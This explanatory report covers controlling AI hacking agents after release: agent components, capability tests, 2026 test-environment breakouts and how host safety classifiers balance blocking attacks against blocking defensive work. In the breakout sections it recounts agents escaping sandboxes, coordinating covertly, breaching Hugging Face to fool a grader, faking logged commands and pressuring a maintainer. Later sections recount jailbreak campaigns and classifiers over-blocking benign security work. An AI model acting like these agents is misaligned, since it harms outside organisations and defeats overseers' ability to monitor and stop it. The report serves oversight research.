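# Controlling AI hacking agents after general release

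## What is an AI hacking agent, and what would it mean to control one?

An AI hacking agent is an AI model, with software and tools around it, that carries out several steps of a computer intrusion by itself, whether or not the target's owner has given permission. Security firms use such agents to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. Criminals and state hacking groups use them to steal data or cause damage. During 2026 the leading developers (the organisations that train the models) put models with strong hacking skills on general sale, with restrictions on hacking work. They offered less restricted versions to users they had checked. Another developer published a comparable model that anyone can download.

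In a laboratory test, one organisation decides which networks the agent can reach, keeps the logs and can shut the agent down. Once the agent is on the market, these responsibilities are split among several companies and individuals, who may never have dealt with each other, and some belong to no one. Working out who can still control an agent requires first knowing what it consists of.

### The parts of an agent

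An agent has five parts, and different parties often supply them:

- The model reads a description of the situation and writes out the next action. On its own it produces only text.
- The framework is the software that turns the model into an agent. It keeps a memory and a plan of work, runs the commands that the model writes and feeds the results back.
- The tools are the programs that the framework can run, such as network scanners, web browsers and password crackers.
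- The credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts with which the agent logs in to other systems. An agent may start with some, or collect them on the way.
- The machines are the computers on which all this runs. Often a company called the host runs the model on its own servers and sells access, while the framework and tools run on a laptop or rented server somewhere else.

Withholding one part of an agent does not reliably disable the rest. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set two OpenAI models to attack a simulated company network. The models got in without login credentials or internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They also built or repaired their own tools, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Supplying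 a part can also have unplanned effects. In an earlier test, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### One penetration test, step by step

In a penetration test, a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Suppose a manufacturer hires a security firm, and the firm uses an agent to test the manufacturer's network. The firm is the operator and the manufacturer is the target owner. Their contract contains a scope, the list of systems and actions that the target owner permits. Here the scope includes the office network but not the machines on the factory floor.

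The agent begins with reconnaissance. It scans the addresses in scope, records which programs respond and their versions, and finds a database server that someone left reachable from the internet.

Next, the agent needs a flaw to exploit. It can check the database's version against public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, or search for a flaw nobody has reported, known as a zero-day. Current models can find zero-days. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, the model found a new memory-corruption flaw in a widely used open-source database.

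To exploit the flaw, the agent writes a small program that sends the server data it cannot handle safely. Exploiting the flaw that Irregular described would let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it and read its data.

The agent moves from the database server through the network. It looks for stored passwords, logs in to a second machine, gains wider rights there and continues until it reaches the goal set in the contract, such as the customer records. It then writes a report explaining each weakness, how the agent exploited it and how to repair it, and the firm gives the report to the manufacturer.

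Without the contract, the same work is a crime. A thief's agent would scan the same addresses, use the same flaw and log in with the same stolen passwords. It would differ only at the end, when it would copy the customer records or lock them for ransom instead of writing a report. Security workers call such skills dual use because they serve both defence and attack. The commands don't show whether the work is permitted, and an operator who tells the model that a contract exists may be lying.

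The operator may also make an honest mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models were connected to the open internet and broke into real systems, although nobody had set out to commit an intrusion.

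### Three forms of release

The most restricted form in wide use is a hosted model open to everyone, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic, which both developed and hosts the model, runs safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the classifiers block penetration testing and exploit writing, and an earlier model answers instead. Some security work remains open to all. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, any user could have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. In the manufacturer's case, a public user of Fable 5.1 could have searched the database's code for the flaw, but the classifiers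 should have blocked a request for the exploit.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted users models with fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Mythos is less restricted, and organisations that do security work can apply to use it. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), when many of them were complaining that the leading models refused their requests. It has since reserved the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved Daybreak users too.

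The two hosted forms overlap. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without passing the vetting, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic supplies both the model and the framework for Claude Security, which gives it more control over what the model does.

The third form is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A user can pair it with a free framework such as ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool that attackers have also adopted. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a vetted-access model from June 2026. Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody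 can recall the model after its release.

Anthropic began vetted access in April with a small group of organisations so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, and it judges that the gap has roughly held. Vetted access therefore gives defenders about half a year before attackers can use comparable open-weight models.

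### Five powers

Control over an agent in use comes down to five powers, and a party may hold one without the others.

A host decides who gets the agent by opening and closing accounts, while an open-weight developer decides once, when it publishes the weights. Governments can also intervene. According to a notice in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Mythos 5 came under US export controls for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

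Any part of an agent can be used to limit what it does. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, the host adds classifiers, and the operator chooses the tools and credentials. None of these limits is complete. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse roughly one attempt in twelve.

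Each party that watches an agent sees a different part of its work. The host can read requests and outputs, and Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for this purpose. The operator has the framework's logs. The target's owner sees traffic arriving on its network and may not know that an AI model is behind it.

Stopping an agent can mean blocking a single request, closing an account, shutting down a rented server or withdrawing a model worldwide.

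The remaining power, answering for harm, is really a duty to repair the damage, pay for it or face punishment. It belongs with the others because a party that expects to answer for harm has a reason to use its other powers.

| Power | Hosted model, open to everyone | Hosted model, vetted users | Open-weight model with a free framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets the agent | Developer and host; government, through export controls | Developer and host, after checking applicants; government, through export controls | Developer and framework author, until they publish; afterwards nobody |
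| Limiting what it does | Developer, host, operator, target owner | The same parties, with looser limits from developer and host | Operator and target owner; the operator can remove the developer's safeguards |
| Watching it | Host, operator, target owner | Host, operator, target owner | Operator and target owner; infrastructure company in part, if the operator rents machines |
| Stopping it | Host and operator; government, by an order to the host; target owner, on its own systems only | The same parties | Operator; infrastructure company, if the operator rents machines; target owner, on its own systems only |
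| Answering for harm | Operator; developer and host where the law makes them liable | Operator, whose identity the host has checked; developer and host where the law makes them liable | Operator, if anyone can identify them; developer and framework author where the law makes them liable |

The columns describe typical cases. A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it has a host's powers over its customers, but they can leave and run the same model themselves. If a free framework sends its requests to a hosted model, the host can still block them.

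The operator appears in nearly every cell, but the operator's powers protect others only when the operator is honest. When an attacker operates an open-weight model on private machines, day-to-day control falls to the target's owner, who can repair flaws, watch the network and disconnect machines. How well these defenses work depends on how capable the agents are.

### What current agents can do

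In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on AISI's simulated networks, completing a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The target was a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in.

On December 1 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network to date, which follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got through in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

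AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get from them. No security team was watching the network or responding, so the test does not measure whether the models could stay hidden from defenders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly that of an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is good evidence that these models can work their way through a well-configured network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

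Irregular tests how well AI models can break into real, current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the highest level of difficulty. On a separate set of tasks in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

The two evaluations seem to conflict over OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the top tier of its risk scale. A model reaches that tier if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. The two disagree partly over what counts as "hardened", because AISI tested a carefully built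 network with nobody guarding it, while Irregular tested individual products, some of them very well protected.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence of how well the model can exploit vulnerabilities or move through a network. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of multi-stage attacks, but Anthropic notes that each laboratory's score on that test comes from different tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank Mythos against OpenAI's models.

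Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of repairs for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Another agent could find any flaw that is still unrepaired. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerability reports in June 2026 as in the record month before Mythos Preview. The count includes reports from every source, so AI's exact share of the rise is unknown.

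### How far today's agents are from full autonomy

Many in the field expect more advanced systems, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has named in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. The paper, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines these agents as AI systems that can autonomously conduct multi-stage hacking campaigns at a level comparable to today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers. At minimum, such an agent must match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with a budget of up to $1 million. It must also set up its own infrastructure, obtain computing power and money, coordinate its copies, and avoid detection and shutdown, all without human supervision.

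The Astra models partly meet the definition's standard for intrusion. They planned and completed a long attack alone, but it took hours against an unguarded network, while the definition requires weeks or months against a well-defended one. In a real espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, AI agents directed by people carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical steps against about 30 targets.

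Ee and colleagues estimated that the full system would arrive between 2028 and 2030. They extrapolated from the length of task that models could complete, assuming that it doubles every seven or eight months, and warned that this method was crude. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its own forecasts during 2026, so the system may arrive earlier than Ee and colleagues estimated.

The published results show much less about the other half of the definition. In the AISI and Irregular tests, the evaluators provided the machines and paid for the computing, so the agents did not have to earn money, rent servers or survive an attempt to shut them down. An agent that could do those things would no longer depend on an operator, and the operator's off switch listed in the table above would no longer stop it.

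## Do the controls of a test environment survive release?

When evaluators switch off a model's safeguards for a test, as AISI did, the environment around the agent has to protect everyone else. It does so with four controls:

- A closed network keeps the agent off the internet. It is only as closed as the services that the agent can reach. If the agent installs software from a server that has an internet connection, a flaw in that server opens a way out.
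- Complete logs record what the agent does. They depend on storage that the agent cannot alter, and on people who read them in time to act.
- A fixed set of targets limits what the agent may attack. An evaluator can enforce it by making all other machines unreachable. If the list exists only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent following them.
- A single off switch lets one organisation end the test. Someone there must first notice the problem, know which runs to stop and have the authority to stop them.

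OpenAI had some version of all four in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents had no direct internet access. To install software, they all used the same internal server, Artifactory, which stores copies of public software packages.

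Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On July 8, some discovered that they could create folders on Artifactory and that other agents could read the folders' names. They began to write messages in the names.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran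 on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory itself that made the server send requests to the internet for them. On July 10 one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's server processed the file, it returned the contents of the server's own private files, including credentials for internal systems. That afternoon another agent used a second flaw to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Within 13 hours, agents had administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

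### What the agents were trying to do

The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning text the models wrote before acting. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have produced the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then began looking for ways to fool the grader. They searched Hugging Face for records that might show how the grader worked.

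OpenAI had never switched on any such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 gave the grader as a reason for joining, and 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' records (an agent could have several reasons). The researchers conclude that the main aim was to understand the grader. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Keeping answer keys off the internet would remove that motive, but agents that wanted to learn about the grader would still have a reason to break in.

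The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of work assignments to others. At least 19 posted cryptographic keys so that other agents could check who had sent an instruction. Some ran experiments because the results would help the other agents, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own scores. OpenAI had not asked for any of this in the tests, but it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over.

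Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in anyway. Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

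These findings about motive are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### Who noticed, and what ended the attack

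Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it, and the company locked the agents out on July 13, the third day. The attack had already shrunk by then. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. The cause remains unclear, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them.

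When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, the company still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 and concerned a different intrusion, in which agents had broken into its research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies then compared records and found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

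OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests at that point, about twelve days after agents had first reached the internet. Shutting down the research model took longer. OpenAI had ended the work that used the model by July 23 and halted all the model's training on July 25. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after heavy traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator rights over the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet see how significant the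 agents' messages were.

OpenAI's main problem was that people did not read the logs in time or act on what they saw. But the logs may also become unreliable. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These fakes were all small, obvious tests, and a more thorough one would have been harder to find.

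### Other incidents in 2026

AISI had its own incident later in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

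AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. On July 28 its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on July 25, three days before anyone noticed it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test.

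Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* discusses this case alongside the breakouts that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed, including Anthropic's four misconfigured tests. OpenAI later disclosed another case involving Australian government systems, and Meta disclosed a case of its own.

### Bad agents or badly closed networks?

These incidents can be read mainly as evidence about the agents. One of the three investigators reads them this way in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which calls the attack "a major warning shot". The agents recognised limits and crossed them, and they cooperated against the test without telling anyone. OpenAI traced part of this to training, where the research model had earned rewards for getting round obstacles by tampering with its surroundings. Such tampering became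 more common during one training run. In AISI's exercise, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. If training produces these habits, a model will still have them after release.

The other reading is that the test conditions caused the behavior. OpenAI calls its incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. This has some support, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. AISI's agents had open internet access and no instruction against deceiving people, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI is also not certain when its agents understood that their actions were real. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that a model's tendency to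 attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the framework and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get.

The faults in the tests gave the agents the opportunity, but they do not explain why so many agents took it after noting that they had no permission. The same faults will occur outside laboratories, where operators will routinely give agents impossible tasks, mistaken instructions and an open internet connection. The hundredfold drop is the best reason to expect better behaviour from released models, but it is OpenAI's own early result, and it holds only for operators who keep OpenAI's framework and instructions in place.

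### What is left in real use

The test environment's closed network does not survive release. An agent that tests a client's systems has to be able to reach them, and most operators will also want it to look up flaws and download tools. A careful operator can still limit the agent's network access, but an attacker has no reason to.

After release, a written scope replaces the test environment's fixed set of targets, and it is a weaker control. In the manufacturer's penetration test, the contract puts the factory floor off limits, but unless somebody also blocks the route to the machines there, only the agent's obedience protects them. OpenAI's agents had a comparable instruction, to use one particular flaw against one particular program, and they discussed that instruction at length while working on ways around it.

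Logs survive release, but different parties hold different parts of them. OpenAI had its agents' reasoning and commands, and it still needed Hugging Face's records to understand what they had done. The two companies matched their records through a few stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name that appeared in both sets of files. After release, a target owner under attack usually doesn't know which host or operator holds the rest of the record. Logs are also becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for AISI (2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than expected.

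A company that hosts a model can still shut it off after release, but this control becomes harder to use. OpenAI could stop every ExploitGym run because all of them were its own. To stop one malicious customer, a host has to find that customer's account among many honest ones or interrupt service for everyone. If the model is open-weight, only whoever runs the machines can shut it off.

Release also brings some controls that the July tests lacked. Hosts screen requests with safety classifiers, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, although they did not test this. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. When OpenAI tried that reviewer on transcripts from the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Limits on use probably also help. Agents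 with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, and some of the July agents had far more room than OpenAI's products allow. These controls do not restrain an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, because the attacker decides how much the model can reason and can leave out the classifiers.

The target owner's defences survive release in every case because they do not depend on who is running the agent. In July they provided much of the protection that the test controls should have provided. However, AISI concedes that in several of its cases, human vigilance alone made the difference between failure and success. Hugging Face also had an unforeseen problem. When it tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face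 instead did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

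## Can a host block attacks without blocking defensive work?

The safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's responders are meant to stop attackers. A host can stop an attack before it reaches anyone's network by blocking the request before the model answers, but it has to decide how much defensive work to block along with the attacks.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale on June 9, 2026, is one example of this choice. Anthropic has published how the model's safeguards work, how testers attacked them and how the company later loosened them.

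### Refusal, classifiers and fallback

A hosted model's first protection is that its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives credential theft as an example. Refusal training is a weak barrier by itself, because attackers lie and the model has to judge a request largely from what the user tells it.

Safety classifiers add a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers work in two steps. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a second AI model, which combines its own result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden hacking conversations and then on attacks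 that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, most of Anthropic's products pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than a refusal. A programmer who triggers the classifiers by accident gets a somewhat worse answer and can keep working. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse.

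An attacker gets the same weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described it as unable to complete the high-risk requests, but in Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, it wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of trials on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, did so in 88.4%. The gap was much smaller when the task was to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description: 78.1% for Opus 4.8 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Fallback therefore removes most of the model's ability to write exploits, but much less of its ability to find flaws.

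Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for hacking requests, as Pogorelec reports, although Anthropic has since released newer Opus models. A newer fallback would be more useful to both honest users and attackers. Anthropic found that Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of the same Firefox trials.

### The safety margin

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security requests into four categories.

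| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from machine to machine, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
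| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first two categories include a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited skills and that security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use tasks. A classifier that reads the conversation cannot verify who is doing the work or who authorized it.

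Anthropic deliberately has Fable 5 block a large fraction of low-risk requests. Any classifier makes mistakes on requests that are hard to tell apart, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

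The margin catches attacks that resemble ordinary work. It also reduces the damage from small jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the requests in the margin and would have to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

Tightening the safeguards also hinders honest users. After the bypass that led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

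### How well the safeguards resist attack

Anthropic first tested whether the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking. It set Fable 5 to block requests outright instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and reported that the model made no progress on its hacking evaluations. In a separate set of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. These results show good coverage, but real attackers would disguise their requests.

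Several groups therefore tried to get past the safeguards. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all hacking tasks. A jailbreak that works on only one task does less damage because the attacker has to start again for the next one.

In the largest effort, Anthropic and the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public bug bounty, a competition that pays people for successful attacks. By June 5 it had drawn about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic estimated the effort at around 1,000 hours, or over 1,000 in its launch announcement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attacks each succeeded on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones.

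The public competitors, however, attacked Opus 4.8 with a similar set of safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. A smaller private competition did target Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic notes that participants in both competitions could not connect their own programs to the model, so they could not use highly automated attacks.

AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards and made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent, but they could not yet reliably get it to carry out a long task from start to finish. AISI called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took, because its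 testers had to adapt their methods to a new setting.

Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI's result probably differs because its experts developed a new jailbreak. If so, the safeguards stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet much more reliably than they stop specialists who have a few days to develop a new one.

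Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, and could try again after being blocked. It succeeded on 5% of tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. Most of the tasks were simple, so the 5% is not an estimate of how often serious attacks would succeed.

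Later tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, gave similar results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or finding a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan tried an automated attacker on 200 questions, half harmful and half dual use, and got useful information on two, both dual use.

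Anthropic or companies working with it produced most of this evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's safeguards, before and after the June change, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. AISI's results are the most useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, because its testers were experts and attacked the released version. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

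### How much harmless work the safeguards block

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. That figure covers requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities as well as hacking, and it includes some correct fallbacks. It is also an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about security, so it is not a false-positive rate for security work.

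Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* makes this last objection on behalf of security teams, whose sessions are far from typical. The company, which sells cloud storage, cited a researcher whose requests for ordinary incident response, attack detection and basic forensics kept falling back to Opus 4.8. Two testers from the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, had the same experience over several weeks. One compared the safeguards to a cement wall. Even tiny questions that touched on security triggered a fallback, as did some unrelated ones. These reports come from a few experienced users and don't show how often fallbacks happen, but they describe work that Anthropic's own list classes as benign.

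False positives have since become less common. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported Anthropic's statement that the classifiers on that model, released in July, would trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered Anthropic's classifiers fell from 42% to 5%. Measures of resistance to attack changed little. A host can always reduce false positives by blocking less and letting more attacks through, but these results suggest that Anthropic had also made its classifiers better at distinguishing attacks from defensive work.

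To measure how often Fable 5.1's classifiers block defensive work, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from older models, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of them each model's classifiers would have blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The result depends on the grader having identified defensive sessions correctly.

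Part of the improvement came from letting any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 allow. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Attackers usually have only the binary, while defenders checking their own company's product have the source. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to guess a user's intent, but it blocks defenders who want to check software bought from somebody else. thezvi notes that the rule favours companies that share only their binaries.

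Anthropic's early testing of Fable 5.2 in November found about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. According to Pogorelec, the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. The 60% figure covers both correct and mistaken cyber blocks, and Anthropic gave no starting rate with that figure, so it is unclear how often the safeguards still block security workers.

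Outsiders can measure some of this. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 set up a test that puts harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and, for comparison, to Opus 4.8. seconds0 warns that any measured rate is a snapshot, because Anthropic runs the classifier on its own servers and can adjust it without changing the model.

### Why most alarms are false

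Attacks are probably a tiny share of what people do with a general-purpose model, so false alarms are hard to avoid even with an accurate classifier.

Suppose a host handles one million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions. It therefore flags 95 attacks and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so about 1 in 200 of the 20,093 flagged sessions is an attack.

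The next table, also invented, shows what happens when the host changes one or both rates.

| Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 19,998 | 1 in 212 |
| 99% | 2% | 1 | 19,998 | 1 in 203 |
| 95% | 0.8% | 5 | 7,999 | 1 in 85 |
| 95% | 0.2% | 5 | 2,000 | 1 in 22 |
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |

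Catching 99% of attacks would stop four of the five that now get through, but flags would be almost as unreliable as before. Cutting the false-positive rate would make flags more reliable and spare thousands of honest users, but all five attacks would still get through. For half of the flagged sessions to be attacks, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,500.

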